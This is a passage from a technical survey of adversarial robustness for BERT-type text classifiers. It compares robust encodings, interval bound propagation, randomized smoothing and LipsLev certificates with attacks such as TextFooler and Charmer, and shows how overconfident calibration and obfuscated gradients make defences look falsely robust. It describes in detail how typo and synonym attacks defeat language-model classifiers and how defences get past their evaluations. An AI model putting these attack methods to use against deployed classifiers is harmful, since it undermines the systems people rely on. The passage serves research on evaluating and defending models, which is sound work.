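
Nobody knows the exact robust accuracy of BERT with the typo corrector under this rule. The corrector uses the surrounding words to interpret each word, so a typo in one word can change its output for another. The possible outputs for each word therefore can't be listed separately and then combined, as RobEn's codes can. The exact figure may be anywhere from 0% to 35.3%. RobEn's exact robust accuracy is 71.3%, so it leads by at least 36 points.

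The beam search was much more informative about ordinary BERT, whose accuracy under attack was 6.6%, so the true figure must be between 0% and 6.6%. Training on four randomly misspelled copies of each text raised accuracy under attack to only 12.2%.

### The price and the limits of the guarantee

RobEn's standard accuracy on unaltered text is 76.1%, a loss of 10.1 points from ordinary BERT's 86.2%. The loss ranges from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI. Most of the loss comes from the clusters, which hide differences between words that BERT would otherwise use. On RTE, RobEn's exact robust accuracy of 49.8% is about what a classifier would score by giving every pair of sentences the same answer, so the guarantee has little practical value there.

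RobEn is less accurate than ordinary BERT on text that hasn't been attacked, so which model labels more texts correctly depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker submits a fraction p of the texts and always finds a damaging typo if one exists. With the average figures, RobEn is more accurate overall only if p exceeds about 12% to 14%. The exact threshold depends on BERT's robust accuracy, which is unknown but lies between 0% and 6.6%.

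RobEn does well even on unaltered text compared with earlier defences that offer a guarantee. Its exact robust accuracy on SST-2, with typos allowed in every word, is 80.7%, which is higher than the standard accuracy of any of Huang and colleagues' character-level networks on the same data. Jones and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 74.9% for the IBP-trained network. But in the results reported earlier, its exact robust accuracy is 73.1%, and 74.9% is the adversarially trained network's accuracy under HotFlip.

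The guarantee covers only the typos the clusters were built for. In their 2024 paper on Charmer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a BERT classifier with agglomerative clusters on SST-2, with a standard accuracy of 83.94%. They restricted Charmer to at most one edit per word, lowercase letters, unchanged first and last letters, and words of at least four letters. It changed the label of only 0.96% of the correctly labelled sentences. They then dropped one restriction at a time:

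| Restriction dropped | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96% |
| Words of at least four letters only | 0.96% |
| One edit per word | 5.46% |
| Last letter unchanged | 71.72% |
| First letter unchanged | 88.93% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 98.09% |

Allowing edits to short words made no difference because RobEn's typo rule already includes them. The clusters were not designed for the other changes. If the attacker inserts a digit into "terrible", the result is not a permitted typo of any vocabulary word, so BERT receives RobEn's placeholder instead of the word. Changing the first letter can have the same effect or move the word into another cluster. With no restrictions, Charmer succeeded on every sentence.

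The 80.7% applies to one perturbation set, so these results do not contradict it, but they raise the question of whether that set is the right one. Jones and colleagues chose it because psychological studies suggest that people can read words with scrambled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attacker may make one word unreadable as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. They also note that real attackers insert and delete spaces, which that set excludes.

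RobEn could in principle build its clusters for a wider set of edits. More words would then share typos, so either the clusters would have to grow or the number of reachable codes would rise. Larger clusters would reduce standard accuracy further, and more codes would make exact checking slower and probably leave more texts vulnerable to attack.

Even under the full restrictions, Charmer may have missed some breakable sentences. Jones and colleagues' exact figures imply that about 2.9% of the SST-2 sentences their classifier labels correctly are breakable, three times the 0.96% that Charmer found. The difference does not prove that Charmer missed any, because the two experiments used separately trained classifiers and somewhat different rules.

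### Encodings for synonyms and later models

The same idea can protect against synonym substitution. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) assigns codes to words in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent. A word without a code takes the code of its closest encoded synonym, or becomes its own code if none of its synonyms has one. Its synonyms that still lack a code then get the same one. Each word has at most ten synonyms, all within a fixed distance of it in a vector space. On IMDB film reviews, BERT with these codes had a standard accuracy of 89.5% and scored 89.3% under each of three attacks, while ordinary BERT fell from 92.3% to between 24.5% and 40.7%.

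Wang and colleagues report no exact figures, and synonyms can still end up with different codes. If just 20 words in a review could each take two codes, there would be over a million encoded reviews to check. Their results also show that the choice of attack can change which defence scores higher. For a convolutional network on IMDB, synonym encoding scored 71.8% and IBP training 71.5% under the genetic attack, but 66.4% and 72.5% under a greedy attack. The greedy attack lowers the upper bound on synonym encoding's accuracy in the worst case to 66.4%, but without exact figures we can't tell which network is more robust.

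*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) reports accuracy about 5 to 10 points higher than that of synonym encoding, again under heuristic attacks. If the classifier also substitutes words at random during testing, part of this advantage may come from the randomness misleading the attack's search rather than from real robustness.

*MockingBERT* (2022) describes RobEn as a preprocessing step that can work with any language model, even when every word contains a typo, but lowers accuracy on unaltered text. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) objects that such encodings require retraining the model, which becomes more expensive as models grow. Both descriptions are fair, because the clusters can be reused across tasks and models, but each classifier must be trained on the codes. The 2023 method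 instead looks up a cluster of similar words for each input word and chooses its output from that cluster.

In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) report a lack of new methods for resisting misspellings since large language models arrived, and suggest that the likely reason is the cost of experimenting with such models.

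## Word substitutions: bracketing the unknown figure between an attack and a proof

Robust encodings allow an exact check because many misspellings of a word share one code, but this doesn't work for synonyms because they chain together too easily. Jia and colleagues found that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, chains of permitted substitutes would put 19,122 into a single group. That group includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a film review classifier needs to tell apart.

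Enumeration also doesn't work, so Jia and colleagues bounded exact robust accuracy from below by certified accuracy, computed with interval bound propagation (IBP), and from above by accuracy under the genetic attack.

### How interval bound propagation proves a label

IBP works with ranges of numbers instead of individual texts:

1. For each word, it collects the vectors of the original and all permitted substitutes, and records the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits describe a box that contains every permitted vector.
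2. It carries the limits through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses an input's lower limit where the weight is positive and its upper limit where the weight is negative. The upper limit does the reverse. A function that never decreases, such as ReLU, simply applies to both limits.
3. At the output, it calculates the lowest margin the limits allow. If that is above zero, the classifier labels every permitted version correctly.

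The amount of computation grows with the number of substitutes rather than the number of their combinations. For example, ten words with nine options each give about 3.5 billion texts but only 90 vectors.

A small invented network shows how the proof can fail on a robust text. The text has one replaceable word with three permitted forms, and each form has a vector (x₁, x₂). The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), margin = 2h₁ − ½h₂

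| | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "great" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| IBP limits | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 6 |

The network labels all three words correctly, with a smallest margin of 1. But IBP's lower limit is −1, so there is no certificate.

Part of the error comes from the box, which contains vectors that belong to no permitted word. At (2, 1), for example, the margin is −0.5, so the network would give the wrong label if any text could produce that vector. The rest comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as independent. IBP combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 2, but h₂ reaches 2 only at (3, 1), where h₁ is 1. This combination gives a lower bound of −1, although the lowest margin in the box is −0.5.

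A smaller box solves the problem. If the three vectors were (1.9, 2.1), (2, 2) and (2.1, 1.9), h₁ would be at least 0.8 and h₂ at most 0.2, so the margin would be at least 2 × 0.8 − ½ × 0.2 = 1.5. IBP training encourages such arrangements, because it minimises

(1 − κ) · loss on the original text + κ · IBP's upper limit on the loss

where κ sets the weight of the second term. The network can reduce that term by moving the vectors of substitutes closer together. Jia and colleagues gave it a trainable layer for this purpose, which transforms each word vector before IBP draws the boxes. Without that layer, or with boxes drawn before it, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the development texts for a convolutional network (CNN).

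### Narrow and wide brackets on film reviews

Jia and colleagues tested three types of network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The genetic attack ran for 40 rounds with a population of 60 texts. Each cell gives certified accuracy first and accuracy under attack second. "Word average" is a small network that averages the vectors of all the words. Data augmentation added four randomly altered copies of each training review.

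| Training | Word average | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8% – 9.6% | 0.1% – 7.9% | 0.0% – 6.9% |
| Data augmentation | 3.5% – 34.6% | 0.3% – 35.2% | 0.0% – 33.0% |
| IBP | 68.9% – 70.5% | 74.2% – 75.0% | 63.0% – 64.7% |

For the IBP-trained CNN, the attack and the proof leave only eight of the 1,000 reviews undecided, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.8 percentage points.

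For the CNN trained with data augmentation, 349 reviews are undecided. The exact figure is near 0.3% if the attack missed many errors, and near 35.2% if the attack was thorough and the proof too loose. Jia and colleagues mention both possibilities. Enumeration in smaller experiments found both a weak attack (HotFlip on an adversarially trained network) and a loose proof (ARC on the ASCC network). We cannot use the midpoint of the bracket as an estimate, because we do not know how far off either bound is.

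Two models can still be ranked when their brackets don't overlap. The IBP-trained CNN is correct on at least 74.2% of the reviews under any permitted substitution, and the CNN trained with data augmentation on at most 35.2%, so IBP training is ahead by at least 39 points on these reviews. But the brackets for normal training and data augmentation overlap for all three types of network. Although augmentation raised the CNN's accuracy under attack by 27 points, these results do not prove that it raised exact robust accuracy.

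The same pattern appeared on SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. For a small network with attention, a mechanism that weighs words against each other, the bracket was 72.4% to 73.7% with IBP training and 1.4% to 70.8% with data augmentation. IBP training certainly leads here, but its lead could be as small as 1.6 points.

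Computing certificates is also much faster than running attacks. For the IBP-trained CNN, computing them for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours on the same reviews. However, IBP training makes each pass through the training data take two to four times as long, and it lowers standard accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. The IBP-trained CNN labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

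IBP training may also have made the remaining errors easier for the attack to find. When the genetic attack broke the IBP-trained CNN, it usually needed to change only a couple of words. Errors that required many changes, which a search is most likely to miss, had almost disappeared. The remaining errors were mostly on reviews where the network's confidence was low before the attack. It had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN and 87% for the augmented one.

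### Why the proof fails on deep transformers

IBP's errors compound with depth. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer outputs x + y and x − y. Both outputs lie between −2 and 2. A second layer of the same kind outputs 2x and 2y, which still lie between −2 and 2. But IBP ignores the fact that the second layer's inputs both depend on the same x and y, so it gives limits of −4 and 4. After 12 such layers, the true limits are ±64 and IBP's are ±4,096.

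The base version of BERT has 12 layers, each with several operations. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried IBP on BERT but could not report any certified accuracy, because the limits grew exponentially with depth and became too loose to use. A useful proof is still possible for a network with attention, such as the small SNLI network. Some researchers have replaced the boxes with zonotopes, shapes that can record how numbers depend on each other, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues list two such methods for synonym substitution in transformers.

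### Certifying an averaged classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids the network's internals altogether. It runs a classifier f on many random alterations of a text and returns the most frequent label. In the notation of *CluCERT* (2025), which randomly masks words and puts in similar ones, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P[f(T(x)) = c]

where T(x) is a random alteration of x. A certificate is possible because texts that differ in only a few words produce similar random alterations.

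Suppose T deletes each word with probability 0.9, and an attacker replaces r words. With probability 0.9ʳ, the deletions remove every replaced word, and what remains follows the same distribution as it would for the original text. The probability of a label can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. If the correct label starts at 0.8, its probability is at least 0.8 − 0.271 = 0.529 after three replacements, which is still a majority. After four, the guaranteed minimum is 0.456, so the proof covers only three replacements. The argument doesn't depend on how f works internally, so it applies to BERT as well as to a small CNN.

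Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so smoothing estimates them by sampling, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Zhao and colleagues capped this chance at 0.1% per text. Across 1,000 texts, that means at most one false certificate on average, which could raise certified accuracy about 0.1 percentage points above the exact figure. They used 30,050 samples per text, so at 1,000 runs of BERT per second, certifying 1,000 texts would take more than eight hours.

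Their own method, CISS, combines smoothing with IBP. A shallow encoder turns the text into a vector, and IBP calculates the greatest distance R̂ that any permitted substitution can move it. CISS then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the vector many times, and a network containing BERT labels each noisy copy. The certificate holds if

R̂ ≤ σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower confidence limit on the winning label's probability, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Even if all 30,000 samples used for the estimate get the same label, p is only about 0.99977, so with σ = 1 the largest distance CISS can certify is about 3.5. IBP has to bound only the shallow encoder, which keeps its bounds from growing extremely wide.

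Zhao and colleagues compared the certified figures with accuracy under ASCC, whose search they used here as an attack.

| Method | Yelp: certified | Yelp: under attack | IMDB: certified | IMDB: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 83.81% | 84.45% | 68.60% | 74.80% |
| SAFER | 80.63% | 80.63% | 69.20% | 69.20% |
| CISS | 90.58% | 91.72% | 76.45% | 78.29% |

For CISS, the bracket is 1.1 points wide on Yelp and 1.8 on IMDB, ignoring the small chance of false certificates. For SAFER, an earlier smoothing method for BERT that substitutes words at random, accuracy under attack equals certified accuracy on both datasets. The attack may have succeeded on every text that SAFER could not certify, but an exact match on two datasets could also be a copying error. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack figures as slightly higher than the certified ones, which is not true of SAFER.

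The certificate covers the vote, not the network that produces the individual votes. The 76.45% certified for CISS does not measure the robustness of ordinary BERT, which scored 5.68% under the same attack on IMDB.

Averaging can also reduce accuracy on unaltered texts. More noise permits larger certificates only if the classifier can still recognise what remains. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports 100% accuracy without smoothing for a classifier that reads text together with an image. Accuracy fell to 75.71% when the smoothing replaced 10% of the text at random, to 32.38% at 25%, and to 3.81% at 50%. If the attacker could only add text at the end, random replacement could be limited to that part, and accuracy was still 88.84% at a rate of 50%.

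### Certificates for insertions and deletions

IBP requires every version of a text to have the same length, so it cannot directly handle inserted or deleted characters. LipsLev, the proof method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, handles them with a Lipschitz constant G, a limit on how much one edit can change the margin. Since k edits can lower a text's margin m by at most kG, the label cannot change if kG < m. With m = 2.3 and G = 1, for example, no two edits can change the label.

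Once G is known, a certificate takes only one run of the classifier, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains for classifiers in general. The usual definition of Lipschitz continuity measures distances between lists of numbers, so it does not apply directly to text, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes. LipsLev instead measures the distance between texts by counting edits, and uses a related distance between sequences of vectors inside the network.

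LipsLev computes G by multiplying the limits of the individual layers, so G can be very loose. In one normally trained network for SST-2, G was about 2,850, and LipsLev certified no texts. Dividing each layer's output by that layer's limit reduces G to at most 1. In the same comparison, this lowered standard accuracy from 89.0% to 62.8%, while always giving the same label would score 55.7%.

Their experiments, which supplied the earlier AG-News example, compare proofs, an attack and an exact figure. The table is for a different variant of the training, which measures vectors by their largest coordinate. Fake-News is a set of news articles, and they tested only 50 of them because of the time required.

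| Dataset | 1 edit: LipsLev | 1 edit: IBP | 1 edit: exact | 1 edit: Charmer | 2 edits: LipsLev | 2 edits: Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 32.33% | 27.77% | 47.87% | 47.90% | 11.60% | 32.97% |
| SST-2 | 14.68% | 33.94% | 39.68% | 39.68% | 0.99% | 19.92% |
| IMDB | 31.37% | 61.50% | 67.43% | 67.43% | 5.90% | 59.77% |
| Fake-News | 85.33% | 85.33% | 86.67% | 86.67% | 68.67% | 76.00% |

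With one edit, accuracy under the Charmer attack is almost exact, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the proofs. On IMDB, LipsLev alone would leave a 36-point bracket, with the exact figure at its upper end. With two edits, the bracket is 7 points wide on Fake-News and 54 on IMDB. The exact figures may again be close to Charmer's, but this is only a guess, because two edits can interact.

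The IBP column comes from a version that Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted to edits of any kind. It has to run the first part of the network on every text within one edit, so it takes about as long as enumeration and is less exact. LipsLev is between ten thousand and ten million times faster. Neither method covers transformers. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in general, and the tokenizer, which groups characters into word pieces before the network processes them, would need its own limit.

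Smoothing can certify transformers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, against insertions, deletions and substitutions by deleting words at random. An inserted word has no effect if the smoothing deletes it, so deletion alone protects against all three kinds of edit.

AdaptDel varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. Earlier methods used one rate for every text, but long texts tolerate more deletions. AdaptDel keeps about the same number of words from every text of above-average length. If it keeps 20 words of a 200-word text, it also keeps about 20 of a 1,000-word text, so it deletes 90% of the shorter text and about 98% of the longer one.

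Compared with fixed-rate methods, AdaptDel and an optimised variant increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50%, but lowered standard accuracy by up to 2 points. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 word pieces and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only four or five more edits, because the text has about 10 million versions with one replacement.

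Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also state that smoothing gives much higher accuracy and stronger guarantees than LipsLev. Their main comparison is between certificates, so it shows which method proves more robustness but doesn't measure how far each certified figure is below the exact one.

### A "certified" figure that came from an attack

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points more than IBP. In the paper's results, 84.3% is the accuracy of a Bi-LSTM under an attack based on particle swarm optimisation. IBP training scored 67.6% under the same attack, which accounts for the 16.7 points. The paper defines only two measures, accuracy on unaltered texts and accuracy under attack, and neither is certified accuracy.

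Under PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, the same Bi-LSTM scored 76.8%. The paper's description of the attacks suggests that they used different synonyms, in which case the 84.3% applies only to substitutes from HowNet. If both attacks chose from the same permitted texts, no valid proof could cover 84.3% of the reviews.

The method could in principle support a proof. It computes a growth bound matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ limits how quickly output i can change with input j. If the inputs change by δ, then

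|change in output i| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

Certifying a prediction would require comparing this limit with the margin. Bouri and Saoud instead add the sum of the matrix entries to the training loss to make the network less sensitive. For an LSTM, the matrix covers only one step, so a proof for a whole review would have to propagate the limit through every word and then through the output layer. The training may well make networks more robust, but the attack figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the true lead over IBP is unknown.

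In one comparison of BERT defences, SAFER's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 9.5%, although Zhao and colleagues had certified its accuracy at 69.2%. The two experiments used separately trained classifiers, and TextFooler can choose substitutes outside the list that the certificate covers. Random errors in SAFER's votes may also have counted as successful attacks.

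## Overconfident classifiers that mislead the search

Attacks such as TextFooler use the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label to guide their search, which stops working when that probability hardly changes between versions of a text. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that making a classifier extremely confident can triple its accuracy under attack without changing the label it predicts for any text.

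### How rounding hides progress from the search

With two labels, the softmax function gives the correct label a probability p that depends only on the margin m:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 40 gives a probability about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1, and a margin of 30 gives one about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ below 1. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, and the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. Both probabilities therefore round to exactly 1.0, as does the probability for any margin above about 17. (With 64-bit numbers, a margin of 30 would still give a value below 1.)

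Suppose three successive substitutions lower a text's margin from 40 to 30, then to 18, and finally to −1. The first substitution lowers the margin but leaves the probability at 1.0. TextFooler keeps a substitute only if it lowers the probability, so it rejects this one and never reaches the misclassification.

Dividing all the scores by 10 before the softmax turns the four margins into 4, 3, 1.8 and −0.1. The probabilities become 0.98, 0.95, 0.86 and 0.48, so the search can now follow the same path to the error.

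Researchers call the divisor the temperature, T. Values above 1 lower the classifier's confidence, and values below 1 raise it. Developers normally use temperature scaling to calibrate a classifier, which means making its confidence match how often it is right. They fit only T, using held-out examples, and do not need to retrain the network (*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, 2026).

### Why the difference must come from the attack

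Changing the temperature does not change any label, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number preserves their order. Each member of B(x) therefore keeps its label, and the classifier's exact robust accuracy stays the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out that, with two labels and a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling can neither create nor remove a difference between the labels of a text and its paraphrase.

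Comparing a network's accuracy under attack at two temperatures is therefore like comparing its accuracy under a weaker and a stronger attack. The higher accuracy overstates the network's robust accuracy by at least the difference between the two.

### Accuracy before and after rescaling

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT on film reviews (the MR dataset, which they call Rotten Tomatoes), tweets sorted into six emotions, and AG-News. They used four attacks from the TextAttack library with default settings. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters.

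The first experiment changed only the temperature of normally trained networks. On MR, DeBERTa's average confidence was already 97.1%, although it labelled only 89.0% of the texts correctly. A low temperature raised its confidence to 99.98%. The experiment then fitted a new temperature on held-out texts, attacked the rescaled network, and ran the original overconfident network on the altered texts that the attack found.

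The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy on MR under each attack, before and after this rescaling, averaged over repeated training runs. The last three rows are for separately trained networks.

| Classifier | Standard | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 89.0% | 31.4% → 31.4% | 17.8% → 17.8% | 20.4% → 20.5% | 20.1% → 20.1% |
| Same network, made overconfident | 89.0% | 37.7% → 31.4% | 54.4% → 17.8% | 59.3% → 20.5% | 65.6% → 21.6% |
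| Normal training, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 33.7% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 21.4% | 59.1% → 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 39.2% → 31.8% | 56.5% → 18.4% | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 39.9% → 33.7% | 58.0% → 17.7% | 64.5% → 25.2% | 67.0% → 25.7% |

When first run on the network made overconfident, TextFooler found at most 49% of the texts that an attack could make the network misclassify. The measured accuracy under attack was therefore more than 36 percentage points too high.

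The same temperature change raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.0% to 53.6% for RoBERTa and from 21.0% to 45.8% for BERT. On AG-News, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 31.6% to 84.8%, so the gap there was at least 53 points. The effect was smaller on the tweets, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.8% to 16.6%.

To test the mechanism, Raina and colleagues had each attack rank the words of each MR text by importance, once on the normal network and once on its overconfident copy. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

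They attribute the low correlation to a weak and noisy signal, but the formula for p suggests a more specific cause, rounding. With two labels, a lower margin always means a lower probability, so without rounding TextFooler would rank the words identically at every temperature. PWWS combines several probabilities in one score, so temperature can change its ranking even without rounding.

Extreme underconfidence also misled the attacks, but less. With a very high temperature, DeBERTa's average confidence on MR was 50.00007%. Only about a dozen 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between 0.5 and that average, which means that many different margins again give the same probability. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 21.0% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 32.2% under DeepWordBug.

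### Training that causes overconfidence by accident

A training method can unintentionally have the same effect. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that Raina and colleagues adapted from image classification. To raise the loss, it shifts the vectors that represent the words instead of editing the text. It does this from several starting points and combines the resulting gradients into one update of the network.

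Before rescaling, DDi-AT beat normal training by 8 to 47 points, depending on the attack. Rescaling cut its lead to at most 2.8 points and removed at least 93% of the apparent gain under each of the four attacks.

Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, a step in DDi-AT that scales every gradient to the same length. Without it, the DDi-AT network's average confidence fell from 99.97% to 96.98%. Adding it to normal training raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%. This is probably because normalisation lets examples the network already labels correctly push the scores apart as strongly as examples it gets wrong.

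PGD, an established adversarial training method that also shifts word vectors, showed the same illusion with normalised gradients. Without normalisation, rescaling left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 19.9% under TextFooler and about 26% under PWWS and DeepWordBug, so rescaling does not lower every defence's score. For another method, ASCC, the published figures with normalisation after rescaling are identical to those without normalisation before rescaling, including the spread between runs. The table omits these figures because the match may be a copying error.

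Overconfidence can also misrank versions of the same defence. DDi-AT's accuracy under PWWS was 61.1% when it took three steps to shift the word vectors and 40.1% when it took seven. After rescaling, the three-step version scored 23.1% and the seven-step version 31.2%. The rescaled figures do not prove which version is more robust, but they remove the evidence for preferring the three-step one.

### Choosing the temperature

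Raina and colleagues urge researchers to rescale classifiers in every robustness evaluation. They recommend at least ordinary calibration, which picks the temperature that makes the correct labels of held-out texts most probable. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running an attack.

Fitting a temperature worked for the overconfident networks but failed for the underconfident one, whose average confidence was still 50.00% afterwards and whose accuracy under DeepWordBug stayed near 32%. Raina and colleagues suggest that it failed because the right temperature lay in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

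Their second method chooses the temperature that makes the attack most successful. It runs DeepWordBug on held-out texts at a series of temperatures, narrowing the range around the one that gives the lowest accuracy. This cut the underconfident network's accuracy to 22.0% under DeepWordBug and 17.8% under TextFooler, but each temperature tried requires another full attack.

As an alternative to rescaling, they also attacked the normally trained network and submitted the resulting texts to the DDi-AT network. Its accuracy on TextFooler's texts was 52.5%, far above the 18.4% after rescaling. They also tried Platt scaling, a more flexible calibration method, but the results were unstable and it sometimes made the illusion worse. On the underconfident network, it raised accuracy under TextFooler to 70.3%.

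Rescaling requires the scores themselves, because the difference between two margins is lost once both probabilities have rounded to 1.0. An evaluator who has the scores could also have the attack rank candidates by margin, which requires no fitted temperature. With two labels, TextFooler would then rank candidates in the same order as it would without rounding. Raina and colleagues do not test this option.

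### Errors that remain hidden after rescaling

Rescaling restores information lost to rounding, but it does not improve the search. Greedy search missed the error in the earlier three-word example even though the probabilities were easy to tell apart, and dividing all the margins by the same number would not have changed that.

Changing the temperature also doesn't correct poor gradient estimates. With two labels, it multiplies HotFlip's estimates for all swaps at a given text by the same factor, so their order stays the same. On Huang and colleagues' film-review classifiers, it could therefore improve HotFlip's first choice of swap only if rounding had distorted the gradients.

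The accuracies after rescaling, such as 17.8% for normally trained DeBERTa under TextFooler, are therefore still upper bounds on robust accuracy. If a defence scores no better than normal training after rescaling, the attack results are no longer evidence that it is more robust, though its exact robust accuracy could still be higher than that of normal training.

### Raising the temperature during training

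As a defence, Raina and colleagues also propose dividing the scores by a high temperature during training and removing the divisor afterwards. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so the network has to push its scores further apart to reach the same loss. Raina and colleagues argue that an attack must then change the scores more to change the label.

However, larger scores alone can't make a classifier more robust, so any real benefit must come from a change in the set of texts it misclassifies. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

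High-temperature training also creates an illusion of robustness. With a training temperature of 200 and normalised gradients, DeBERTa scored 56.6% on MR under TextFooler, but 26.8% after rescaling. The comparable network trained at temperature 1 scored 18.8% after rescaling, so the apparent gain of 38 points shrank to 8, with considerable variation between training runs. Standard accuracy fell by 1 point.

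The remaining gain depends on the dataset. High-temperature training made little difference on the tweets and made the results worse on the full AG-News training set. On that full set, after rescaling, training at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only 10,000 training items, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. Raina and colleagues could not explain the difference.

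In image classification, too, the apparent benefit of a high training temperature depends heavily on the attack. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a network at temperature 100. It kept 94.3% accuracy under one gradient-based attack but only 37.3% under another.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) includes high-temperature training in a benchmark of defences for text classifiers. Wang and Lin credit it with counteracting the illusion of robustness, but their main text describes no rescaling before the attacks. With a training temperature of 10, DeBERTa's accuracy on MR under TextFooler rose from 9.9% to 47.8%. At the same temperature, Raina and colleagues measured a rise from 18.8% to 23.2% after rescaling. The experiments differ in their training details, so this does not prove that the larger gain is an illusion,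 but overconfidence could produce a gain of that size.

Wang and Lin also treat needing more queries as a sign that a model is harder to attack. For BGE-M3, another pretrained model in their benchmark, high-temperature training raised the average number of queries TextFooler used on MR from 94 to 171. But a search without useful guidance could also need more queries, because it would spend them on words that hardly matter.

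Other researchers still test defences with TextAttack's default settings, under which overconfident networks had looked robust. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, uses them to run TextFooler, PWWS and a third attack. There seems to be no independent replication of the miscalibration study and no published objection to it, although a limited search could have missed either. Raina and colleagues tested only BERT-type networks and leave open how strongly overconfidence misleads attacks on large generative models.

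## Published defences that failed under stronger attacks

In the miscalibration experiments, several training methods looked robust until Raina and colleagues repaired the attacks. Six years earlier, researchers had retested a group of published defences for image classifiers with better attacks, and most of them failed.

### Image defences that misled the attack

An attack on an image classifier usually changes every pixel by a small amount. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the loss changes with each pixel (the gradient), moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the edge of that range, and repeats this many times. If the gradient doesn't point towards a higher loss, the attack may fail even when the permitted range contains many misclassified images.

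In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the nine defences presented without proof as robust to an attacker with full knowledge of the network, among those accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that their design denies the attack a useful gradient but leaves the network's errors in place. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits set in each defence's own paper.

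Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.68. A small change in brightness usually doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient with a smooth approximation of it.

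Another defence resizes each image to a random size and adds random padding before classification, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Its designers attacked only a small, fixed set of draws and called a wider attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues overcame the randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws. PixelDefend first moves an image towards versions to which a second network assigns higher probability. This takes so many steps that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control when it is computed back through them. A simple approximation solved this problem.

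| Defence | Images | Original figure | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

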